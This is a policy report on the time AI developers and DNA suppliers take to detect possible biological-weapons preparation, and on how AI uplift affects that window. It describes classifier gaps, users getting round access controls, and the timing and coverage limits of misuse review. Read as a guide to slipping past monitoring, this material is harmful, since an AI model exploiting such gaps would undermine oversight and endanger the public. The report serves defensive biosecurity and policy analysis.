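Planners could assume a typical attacker, who still has much to learn, or follow the IAEA in assuming that everything except the controlled material is ready. In biology, the second assumption would mean a skilled person with a working laboratory.

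The numbers in this example are arbitrary. Suppose a typical attacker needs 40 more weeks to prepare after the first observable act, and a ready one needs 4. A supplier reviews its 1,000 customers at fixed intervals. Each review catches any attacker who has begun to prepare, but also wrongly flags 1% of customers. Stopping an attacker takes two weeks.

| Time between reviews | False alarms a year | Typical attackers stopped in time | Ready attackers stopped in time |
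|---|---|---|---|
| 38 weeks | About 14 | All | 5% |
| 8 weeks | 65 | All | 25% |
| 2 weeks | 260 | All | All |

Planning for the typical attacker cuts the number of reviews and false alarms by a factor of 19, but misses about 19 in 20 ready attackers. An intermediate interval of eight weeks still misses three-quarters of them. Most of the benefit against ready attackers comes only when the interval is nearly as short as the cautious assumption requires.

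The historical cases suggest that attackers who need little preparation are more dangerous than the rest, which weakens the case for the long interval even if such attackers are rare. Aum spent years on biological weapons and harmed nobody with them, while the two non-state attacks that did make people ill probably took months at most. Two attacks cannot prove a pattern, but they are a reason to doubt that monitoring should be planned around the typical attempt, which may be typical only of attempts that fail.

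Caution can do harm beyond taking up staff time. In 2002 the US attorney general publicly named another scientist, Steven Hatfill, as a "person of interest" in the anthrax case. The government cleared him six years later and paid $5.82 million to settle his lawsuit, according to the National Research Council's timeline. Exaggerated fears of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction also helped lead the United States into the Iraq War, according to CTC Sentinel. Bergen nevertheless ends with the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

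A regulator can limit the burden by using the short interval only for customers who could plausibly be ready, such as those with relevant training and access to a laboratory. Other customers could have a longer interval, much as the IAEA allowed longer detection times for some states. But this approach depends on how well the monitor knows its customers. If a supplier cannot tell a beginner from an expert, the regulator should use the short interval for both and keep the first response to an alarm mild.

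## Adjusting the estimate for help from AI models

An estimate of preparation time based on past cases is too long if AI models now save attackers time. The size of the error is hard to determine because most studies report uplift, which covers three effects. A model may help someone finish sooner, make them more likely to succeed, or let them attempt something they previously could not. Only the first effect shortens preparation time, while the other two increase the number of cases that monitoring must catch.

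### Time, success and the number of attempts

Public warnings have mostly been about who could succeed rather than how fast. In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models might soon provide "novice uplift", or help for people with little scientific training (Fortune, 2025). The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

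Such help can make monitoring less adequate even if preparation takes as long as before. Suppose, using arbitrary numbers, that ten people a year try to prepare an attack, each has a 2% chance of succeeding if nobody intervenes, and monitoring stops 90% of those who would have succeeded. On average there would be one attack every 50 years. If AI tripled the number of people who try and doubled their chance of success, there would be one about every eight years. To get back to one in 50 years, monitoring would have to stop more than 98% of those who would have succeeded. The regulator would need checks with a higher detection probability. Checking more often would not necessarily be enough, because the attackers are no faster than before.

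The number of attacks would probably rise more slowly than laboratory skill, because that skill is only one of the things an attacker needs. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, asked forecasters about a laboratory trial of AI help for novices. They thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high, though this is a judgement about a hypothetical result.

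Raising an attacker's chance of success can also shorten preparation, because failed attempts take time. If each attempt at a step takes four weeks and AI raises the chance of success from 25% to 50%, the average time to the first success falls from 16 weeks to 8, even though each attempt still takes four weeks. A regulator should include this reduction when planning for a typical attacker, but not when planning for the shortest plausible time, because that estimate already assumes that the first attempt succeeds.

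### What the trials measured

The first uplift studies compared written plans. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) found no significant difference between the plans of people who had a language model and those who had only the internet. OpenAI ran a similar study in 2024 of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are long out of date and neither study included laboratory work.

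The best evidence on physical work comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, an American research group, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone on five laboratory tasks, in 39 four-hour sessions, without instruction from staff. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

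Only 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of those without completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. The group with AI got further on average, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

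In the trial, the group with AI succeeded about six days sooner on one task, but the researchers found no significant difference in time on the other tasks or on the core tasks as a whole. Part of the six-day difference comes from more people in the AI group succeeding at the task (69% against 55%), because the statistical method averages over everyone and counts people who never succeeded as still working when the trial ended. Participants could also work on several tasks at once, so finishing one sooner might mean they started it first.

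AI may still save time, because so few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which an attacker starting from nothing would have to do. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which compared staff who had never done laboratory work, some with a reasoning model and some with only the internet. Those with the model tended to do better, but with about ten participants the difference was not statistically significant.

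AI developers run their own trials and publish them in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before releasing it. In April 2026 Anthropic reported one for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, each had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol. Six used only the internet, ten used an older Claude model and twelve used Mythos Preview. Graders looked for 18 kinds of error, any of which would make the protocol fail. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for the group with the older model, and nobody produced a complete protocol. Because everyone had the same 16 hours, the trial measured how much better the protocols became but not how much sooner they could have been ready.

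Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, published two months later, included a figure for time saved. In a benign exercise, six biologists, each working with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from disease. Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, with an average of 72.5. If 16 hours counts as two working days, the average implies a speed-up of about 36 times.

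The 16 hours were measured, but the 72.5 days are the graders' estimate of how long the work would have taken without the model, which every team had. The result was a written plan that nobody tested in a laboratory. In a separate trial for the same card, teams without expertise planned a harmful scenario. They reported the least help with acquisition and production, and scrutiny found critical gaps in every plan.

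Later cards give smaller and vaguer numbers. In September 2026 the biology experts who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, a level defined partly as saving an expert "meaningful time". Seven of nine participants in that card's planning exercise thought the task would have been impossible without the model. In Anthropic's November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*), the estimated time to reproduce the teams' work without the model was 15 working days. For Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, it was 8.4 days. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

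The gap between the June and November figures is more likely due to differences between the exercises' problems than to AI saving far less time in November. The estimates would be much more useful to a regulator if developers used the same exercise and graders for every model and had some teams work without AI.

Other developers' documents are less useful for estimating how AI models affect preparation time. OpenAI decided to treat the reasoning version of GPT-5 as having "High capability" in biology and chemistry under its own safety framework, and Google's 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro compares the model with experts on knowledge tests. A capability category can justify stronger safeguards, but it doesn't provide a number of weeks to subtract from the estimate.

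Most of these trials used models without their usual safeguards, so they show what a model can do rather than what the public can get from it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. An estimate of the shortest plausible preparation time should still use the results without safeguards, because safeguards sometimes fail and users of open-weight models can remove them.

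### Why test scores do not convert into weeks

AI models do very well on written biology tests. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. It would help regulators if they could convert such scores into preparation time saved, because the tests are quick to run on every new model.

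Two studies published in February 2026 show why that does not work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of written and computer-based tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on some tests they beat experts. But in Active Site's trial, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than those without it. The gap between a fourfold gain and no detectable gain is too large to ignore, although the comparison is imperfect. Zhang and colleagues had only 10 people for the written tests and 47 for the programming tasks, and the two studies did not use identical models.

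Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why AI models that do well on test questions may help novices less in the laboratory. Experts write the test questions and include the right technical details, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Some of the skill is also physical, which fits the argument that tacit knowledge slows preparation. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after seeing it.

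Answering questions may also take up only a small part of the total time, which would limit how much time a model can save. If someone spends 40 hours of a ten-week project looking for information, a model that answered every question instantly and correctly would save one working week. A model with a higher test score could not save more than that unless it also prevented mistakes.

Experts can misjudge how much AI models help. Before the results of Active Site's trial were known, subject specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help them. A regulator who asks experts how much time a model saves should expect errors of this size and ask for a range.

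Active Site's result may understate the help that current models can give, because it tested models from mid-2025 and much better ones have appeared since. Some of the participants' difficulties came from wrong answers, which newer models may give less often. The participants were also inexperienced with AI. They had four hours of training in using it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

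This reply is probably right about the direction of change, but it does not establish the size. Within the trial, people who used AI more did not do better on the one task where the researchers could check. Anthropic's trials show clear gains in written protocols between older and newer models, but that kind of improvement mattered least in Active Site's laboratory. Only another laboratory trial with current models could settle the question. Even so, *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI outside them. GovAI also wants researchers to start designing trials for experts. Both laboratory trials recruited novices, but an attacker who already has the skill would need the least preparation time.

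Until better evidence exists, regulators should treat Active Site's result as a reason to doubt that AI models greatly shorten laboratory work, but not to assume that they don't shorten it at all.

### The arithmetic of partial acceleration

Even a very large speed-up has a limited effect if it applies to only part of the work. The calculation is the one that computer scientists call Amdahl's law:

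new time = unaffected part + (affected part ÷ speed-up)

Take an arbitrary preparation time of 40 weeks and suppose that AI can speed up half of it. With a twofold speed-up, the affected 20 weeks become 10, and the total falls to 30. With a tenfold speed-up, the total is 22 weeks. No speed-up of that half, however large, can bring the total below 20. The result depends at least as much on the share of the work that AI affects:

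| Share of the 40 weeks affected | Twofold speed-up | Fourfold speed-up | Tenfold speed-up | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 35 weeks | 32.5 weeks | 31 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Half | 30 weeks | 25 weeks | 22 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Three-quarters | 25 weeks | 17.5 weeks | 13 weeks | 10 weeks |

Anthropic's estimate of a 36-fold speed-up looks much less alarming when applied only to written planning. If that planning took five of the 40 weeks, doing it 36 times as fast would cut the total to just over 35 weeks. The pooled estimate of 1.4 from Active Site's trial does not belong in the formula because it is a change in the chance of success, which is a separate effect from a speed-up.

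The formula also assumes that the affected and unaffected work happen one after the other. If an attacker can plan while waiting eight weeks for something else, planning faster may save no time. Experts should estimate the effect of AI on each stage separately, then calculate the new total, accounting for overlaps.

For each stage, the right comparison is with people who had no capable AI model, because the historical cases predate such models. Developers often compare a new model with the previous one, which can make the total effect look small. If three successive models each make the work 1.3 times as fast as the model before, together they make it 2.2 times as fast. In its April card, Anthropic avoided this problem by measuring uplift against the tools available in 2023.

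### Where the saving falls

A monitoring interval depends on the time left after the first observable act, so it matters whether AI saves time before or after that act. Suppose again that preparation takes 40 weeks and the first observable act comes in week 20, and that AI makes one half of the work twice as fast. Preparation then takes 30 weeks either way. If AI speeds up the first half, the observable act comes in week 10, which still leaves 20 weeks to notice and respond. If AI speeds up the second half, only 10 weeks are left.

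The evidence so far suggests that AI saves more time on planning than on physical work. The savings were large in Anthropic's paper exercises and small in Active Site's laboratory, and Anthropic's non-expert teams reported only weak help with acquisition and production. If that pattern holds, AI has shortened the time a supplier has to respond after someone tries to obtain controlled material, but by less than the headline figures suggest. An AI company has lost more time, because its response time starts at the first suspicious question and so includes the planning that follows.

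Small time savings matter more when the attacker is nearly ready. In the earlier supplier example, a ready attacker needed four weeks and stopping them took two, which left two weeks between reviews. If AI made half of the attacker's remaining work twice as fast, the four weeks would become three. Stopping them would still take two, so the supplier would have to review its customers every week. Cutting preparation time by a quarter would therefore halve the permitted interval and double the false alarms, from 260 a year to 520. If preparation time fell to its lower limit of two weeks, the response would use all of it.

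### How long an estimate stays valid

An estimate that includes help from AI needs an expiry date because AI models keep changing. The IAEA's conversion times, by contrast, were the same in 2022 as in 2001, because the chemistry of plutonium does not change.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, gives an idea of how fast models are improving by tracking their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR found that time horizons had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a newer set of tasks, and were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year.

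These are largely software tasks, and the longest horizons are for tasks whose answers a computer can check. A doubled time horizon does not mean that laboratory work takes half as long. The biology results from 2026 appear to show much less improvement. Experts who tested both Claude Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September rated Mythos 5.1 as equal or slightly worse for biological uplift. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, found only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 in biology, although Opus 5.5 matched or slightly exceeded it in AI research. In November METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but it based this mainly on a programming task and information from Anthropic about AI research.

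The time horizon is therefore a reason to check the estimate often, but it is a poor guide to how much to change it. Laboratory trials alone cannot keep up with new models. Active Site finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026. By then, newer models had replaced the ones it tested. Anthropic produced four versions of Mythos between April and November 2026. GovAI recommends running such trials every six months if possible, and considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than cost.

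Six months is also a reasonable limit on how long to use the regulator's estimate. It should expire sooner if a new model does clearly better in a repeated biology exercise, or if a laboratory trial finds a significant time saving. A gain in programming alone should prompt a new biology test but not automatically change the deadline. It is best to agree in advance which results would shorten the monitoring interval, because AI companies and suppliers will need time to hire reviewers or change their systems.

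An estimate that stays in force for six months also has to be cautious enough for the models available at the end of that period. In the 40-week example, with half the work affected and a twofold speed-up today, preparation takes 30 weeks. If that speed-up tripled in six months, matching the growth in time horizons, preparation time would fall to about 23 weeks. The speed-up in biology will probably grow more slowly than that, but the regulator can avoid predicting it by planning for the lower limit of 20 weeks, which is only about three weeks shorter than the fast forecast.

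When planning uses the lower limit, the main thing to check is how much of the work AI affects. If AI began to help with half of the 20 weeks of work that it previously did not affect, for instance by operating laboratory equipment, the lower limit would fall to 10 weeks. Each review should therefore recheck the stages that the previous review listed as unaffected by asking people who do that kind of work whether it still takes them as long.

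## Measuring how quickly AI companies notice misuse

When a deadline starts at the first suspicious question to an AI model, usually only the developer can meet it. Developers should be able to work out how long they take to respond from the dates of messages, alarms and bans, but they publish very few of those dates. The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which includes five cases of worrying biological research done with the company's models. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published such evidence before. The cases suggest that software can block a single answer immediately, but people may need weeks to recognise a worrying project.

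### From a blocked answer to a recognised user

The fastest layer of monitoring is the classifier, an automated system that labels requests or answers as dangerous and can block them immediately. Anthropic's classifiers scan both the user's messages and the model's answers in real time. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes similar monitors on every product that uses its frontier models.

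A block prevents only one answer. The user still has the same aim and whatever they learned from earlier answers, so even a quick block does not end the monitoring latency if nobody investigates it.

Automated review after a conversation is slower than review during it, but Anthropic explained in 2025 that it can be more accurate because the classifier has more time and computing power. Software can also examine a user's whole history and find a pattern where no single message stands out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, warns that companies find it hard to define an abusive pattern without invading privacy or flagging harmless research.

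Developers may stop using some of the layers they have described. By February 2026 Anthropic had made later monitoring a lower priority because the results were not "actionable enough". That decision mainly affected searches for techniques that defeat the classifiers, rather than investigations of particular users, but a regulator should still ask which layers are running now.

The next step is human investigation. At OpenAI, a blocked answer triggers automated review, and people step in "when needed". According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators work out what a user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is, then ban the accounts involved.

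Monitoring latency therefore has three parts:

monitoring latency = time until the first alarm + wait for a reviewer + time the reviewer needs to judge it

Consider a hypothetical company where automated review runs once a week, a flagged account waits four days for a reviewer, and the reviewer needs two days to assess it. Misuse that begins just after one automated review can continue for 13 days before anyone recognises it. Running the automated review every hour would cut this to about six days. To reduce the delay much further, the company would need more reviewers or better-organised ones.

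Tips from outside can reveal misuse that a company's own systems missed, but the company can't control when they arrive. In April 2026, a tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had used its models outside their assigned work. They had been able to do so for several weeks, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview, one of its strongest models, without the biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), but nobody at the company had noticed it in the preceding weeks.

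### Five cases from one company

Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries in its five biological cases. In all five, users got round controls on who could use Claude. The cases were not written up as measurements of latency, but they can be read that way:

| Case | Time before Anthropic noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application for virus research | Classifier blocked the request at once | Bans within the same month; operator back within days |
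| Influenza research | Several weeks and thousands of messages | Ban |
| Grant application through a reseller | Not published; drafting took about an hour | Ban |
| Two toxin projects | Not published | Bans in May 2026 for breaking location rules |

In the first case, which began in May 2026, someone asked for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work would take place at a military research institute. That combination led Anthropic to investigate further, even though its classifier had blocked every related exchange. Investigators linked the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Before the end of May, Anthropic had banned the associated accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities.

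Tracing one blocked request to a much larger operation took less than a month, which was quick compared with the other cases. But the operator regained access within days, and the research continued, with Claude helping to edit its written results. The ban would not have stopped the work if it had been preparation for an attack.

Banning a user achieves little if they can return and the company has to detect them from scratch each time. Using arbitrary numbers again, a user who repeatedly goes unnoticed for three weeks and then loses access for three days has access seven-eighths of the time. How long a banned user takes to return, and how long the company takes to recognise them, therefore matter as much as the first detection.

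The influenza case gives the clearest figure for how long a whole project went unnoticed. Anthropic discovered it in May 2026, after the researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The work could have contributed to a strain with greater pandemic potential, though the plan was at a very early stage. Long before anyone recognised the project, classifiers on the stronger models had confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design.

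A delay of several weeks would leave plenty of time to stop the typical attacker in the earlier supplier example, but it would be too long for the ready attacker, whom a company would have to notice within two weeks.

In the third case, a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on a family of viruses. The draft took about an hour and included the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The classifiers did not intervene because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A reviewer would first have had to separate this customer's messages from everyone else's.

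A review after the conversation could not have prevented the hour of help, but it could still have come early enough to matter, because a grant application comes well before the laboratory work it describes. The deadline for a review depends on how much preparation remains when the conversation ends, not on how long the conversation lasts.

The classifier let the two toxin projects continue largely uninterrupted, as Anthropic intended. Anthropic built it to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these researchers were designing new molecules, mostly with medical aims. Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from places where it does not offer the service, so the dates of the bans do not show when anyone recognised the biological risk. One researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude, which suggests months of use. Anthropic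 concludes that classifiers cannot be the only safeguard for such work and favours trusted access, which limits sensitive capabilities to users it has checked.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company did not say how many had this potential. The company also did not say when each effort began or which ones it already knew about, so the count does not measure latency.

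Regular searches of this kind would at least limit the time before the first alarm. If a company searched every 30 days, a project that the search could detect would go unnoticed for at most 30 days, and for 15 on average. Reviewers would then have to sort through about 35 efforts to find the few that deserved an investigation.

### Suspicion without proof of intent

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, on the virus case: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

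Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody can tell whether or how the research was connected to a state weapons programme. The pathogens already circulate in parts of the world, so there are good reasons to study them, and armed forces also fund research to protect their own troops. Koblentz would want to know about the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and any other evidence that the country has a weapons programme before judging whether work belongs to one. Getting round access controls could be a sign of secrecy, or the scientists may have wanted the best tools for their careers.

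Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, was more alarmed. He described the cases to Volz as "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. The published evidence fits Koblentz's reading better, because Anthropic could not establish the purpose of the work and withheld the details that outsiders would need to check Weber's claim.

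Researchers can still measure latency despite this uncertainty, because the measurement ends when a reviewer recognises activity as suspicious and doesn't require proof of a crime. But the measurements show how long Anthropic took to notice questionable research by working scientists, several of them with state support. The individuals and small groups that a monitoring interval is mainly meant to catch may behave differently, so the measurements may not apply to them.

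Anthropic might notice a lone beginner sooner. It considers openly malicious requests a sign that a user is not very sophisticated, and its classifier targets the help that novices would want. But a beginner may have no institution or grant to attract an investigator's attention, as the military institute did in the first case. Five cases are too few to show which effect is stronger, especially since Anthropic chose them for being notable rather than typical.

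### How long an attacker would need the model

Later review has more chances to catch attackers who need help over a long period. According to NTI, OpenAI consulted biology and security experts and concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of continued interaction with AI. It therefore concentrated on detecting prolonged patterns of malicious use. Anthropic similarly assumed in its February 2026 risk report that non-experts would need dozens of queries over weeks, if not months.

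If a user asks five dangerous questions a week, each with an independent 10% chance of raising an alarm (both figures are arbitrary), the chance of at least one alarm passes 90% with the 22nd question, in the fifth week. Someone who asked all 22 questions in one afternoon would be just as likely to raise an alarm, but would probably have the answers before a reviewer looked at the alarm. Treating the questions as independent is also optimistic, because one person's questions tend to resemble each other, and software that misses the first may well miss the rest.

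The assumed preparation time also determines how much a brief failure of the classifiers matters. A one-day gap could be enough for an attacker who needs help for an afternoon, but is of little use to one who needs it for months. Anthropic had estimated that a publicly known, highly effective way of defeating the classifiers would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or about 36 to 73 days a year. In February 2026 it knew of no such case in more than six months, although weaknesses that its testers found privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped.

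Anthropic said in February that it was unsure whether a non-expert could get a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out without further help. The reseller case makes that possibility harder to dismiss, because a newer model drafted a long technical document in about an hour, but the case does not show that a novice could carry out such a plan. In Active Site's trial, eight weeks of AI access did not significantly improve novices' success at the core laboratory tasks.

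The assumption of prolonged use is therefore plausible for beginners but weaker for attackers who already have laboratory skills, who also have the least preparation left. For skilled attackers, a regulator should assume that all the useful answers may come in the first session, and should ask whether review would identify the person before they finished the physical work.

### Traffic outside the monitoring

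A latency figure covers only the activity that a company monitors. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on any conversations on the platforms it used to collect human feedback on its models. The approximately 50,000 people with access generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's account of the company's August 2026 risk report. The setting that turned off the classifiers' blocking also turned off the records that would have alerted reviewers.

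Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to read every message that people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the testers' transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

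The search shows that software can narrow an enormous backlog of conversations to a number that a small team can read. Volume is therefore a poor reason for slow review, at least where a company has kept the conversations. But these users were contractors, many doing assigned work, and a search of conversations from the general public would probably produce more alarms that a person would have to assess.

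The delay is more worrying than the result. If one of the contractors had been preparing an attack in May 2025, Anthropic might not have found the conversation for eleven months. Its first risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap still existed, did not cover these platforms. In August the company raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed at that time from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that other similar problems were more likely to exist than it had thought.

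A regulator should ask for coverage as well as speed. As an illustration with arbitrary figures, suppose a company monitors 90% of its traffic, its systems raise an alarm for 80% of the misuse they monitor, and reviewers recognise 75% of those cases before the deadline. The chance of noticing a given case in time is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 54%, but the company could advertise that it meets its deadline 75% of the time.

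### What developers publish about their speed

OpenAI describes its steps for handling misuse but gives almost no times for them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* states that the company aims to revoke access "immediately" once it determines that a user has committed a bannable offence. This aim covers only the time between the decision and the ban, so a company could meet it and still take two months to reach the decision. OpenAI's account of its biology safeguards sets no limit on how long automated or human review may take.

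One press report on misuse of ChatGPT doesn't show how quickly OpenAI noticed it. According to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, hundreds of users asked ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions concerned poisons. Experts later judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", and OpenAI banned the users. Later review evidently found what the first layer had let through, but Pearl gives no dates for individual questions and bans, so the delay could have been an hour or a month.

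The Frontier Model Forum's overview describes the safeguards of its members, including Google, as a group. It distinguishes real-time filters from monitoring of accounts over time, and notes that only some members mention account monitoring in their safety frameworks. It gives no times for review or bans. According to the forum, the frameworks do not specify which monitoring techniques suit biological risks.

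Anthropic publishes more than the others, including several durations and an embarrassing failure, but it does not give a usual or maximum time for review. Because the others disclose less, a regulator who relied only on published figures might wrongly conclude that Anthropic was the slowest. Gounder reports that Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, praised the company for finding the cases and making them public, but noted that its efforts were voluntary.

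A regulator could compare companies if each reported five dates for every confirmed case of misuse: the first relevant message, the first alarm, the first human review, the ban, and the user's return, if there was one. The first three dates give the monitoring latency, and the last two show whether the ban lasted. Companies could report the dates in confidence, without sharing the conversations.

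Even with complete dates, a company's monitoring would look faster than it is, because the dates exist only for the misuse it found. If a company noticed ten of 20 harmful projects, five of them within two weeks, it could truthfully report a median latency of two weeks, even though it had caught only a quarter of all the projects in that time.

### When a company keeps no record

Some business customers use AI models under zero data retention, which means the developer does not store their prompts or the model's answers. A classifier can still block an answer, because it needs the text only for a moment. But nobody can review the conversation later, so investigators who receive a tip cannot check what the user asked or when the activity began. Anthropic could search eleven months of contractor conversations only because the transcripts still existed.

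Many customers have good reasons for wanting this privacy, such as legal duties to protect medical or financial information. But in June 2026 Anthropic required at least 30 days' storage of prompts and answers for its strongest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It then deletes them automatically, unless a safety investigation is under way or the law requires it to keep them. Anthropic justified the change by citing the models' increased capabilities, some of which can serve malicious as well as benign purposes.

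The rule also covers customers who use the models through a cloud provider. *Data retention*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, explains that some models are unavailable to customers who do not let Amazon store their data and share it with the developer.

Keeping conversations for 30 days is short compared with the projects developers say they expect. If an attacker used a model for 12 weeks and a reviewer first looked at the end, the record would cover only about the last third. A company that searched its records every 90 days would never see two-thirds of the conversations, because it would already have deleted them. It would therefore have to search at least every 30 days. A company could also keep the date and type of each alarm for longer than the conversation, which would preserve some of the pattern while revealing much less about the user.

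Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that customers objected to the 30-day rule and that Anthropic was retreating from it by September. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated monitoring with the option of storing the data on cloud systems that the customer controls. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. Under Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, customers without it or another express authorisation must still accept 30 days' storage for models such as Fable 5.1. In August OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which is meant to monitor for misuse without retaining prompts or answers.

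These systems could protect privacy while still allowing later review, but their effect on latency depends on what happens after an alarm. If an investigator can open the relevant conversation at once, the customer's control of the storage adds little delay. If the investigator first has to ask the customer, the wait adds to monitoring latency, and the request might alert the person under suspicion. If the system keeps only an alarm and no text, a reviewer may be unable to tell a vaccine project from a harmful one. Before accepting such a system in place of stored records, a regulator should have the company demonstrate how long an investigator takes to gather enough evidence to judge an alarm.

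## Checks on gene synthesis, laboratories and outbreaks

If an attacker never uses a monitored AI model, or the company that runs the model keeps no record, the warning has to come from someone else. Sellers of made-to-order DNA and the authorities that oversee laboratories can act while the attacker is still acquiring materials, before an attack is possible. Public health agencies usually have nothing to detect until after a release, when preparation is over and they have to act before the disease spreads further.

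### A check that can hold up the attacker

Public guidance describes synthesis screening as starting with two checks. Software compares the order with known sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and the seller checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the product. If either check raises a concern, the seller investigates before deciding whether to ship. The US health department's guidance, explained in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, also recommends that everyone involved in the transfer of a sequence of concern keep records of it.

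A DNA seller has an advantage over an AI company because it can hold an order until it has finished reviewing it. An AI model answers in seconds, so if a reviewer reads the conversation a week later, the user has already had the answer for a week. If a seller's review takes ten days, the attacker has to wait ten days for the DNA, and the seller can still stop the order. For synthesis screening, the probability of detection therefore matters more than the speed of review.

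Slow reviews still cause problems, mostly for honest customers. Suppose a seller receives 10,000 orders a month, flags 1% of them and spends three hours on each flagged order (all arbitrary figures). That is 300 hours of work a month, or about two full-time staff. With only one reviewer, the backlog would grow every month, and the seller would be tempted to flag fewer orders.

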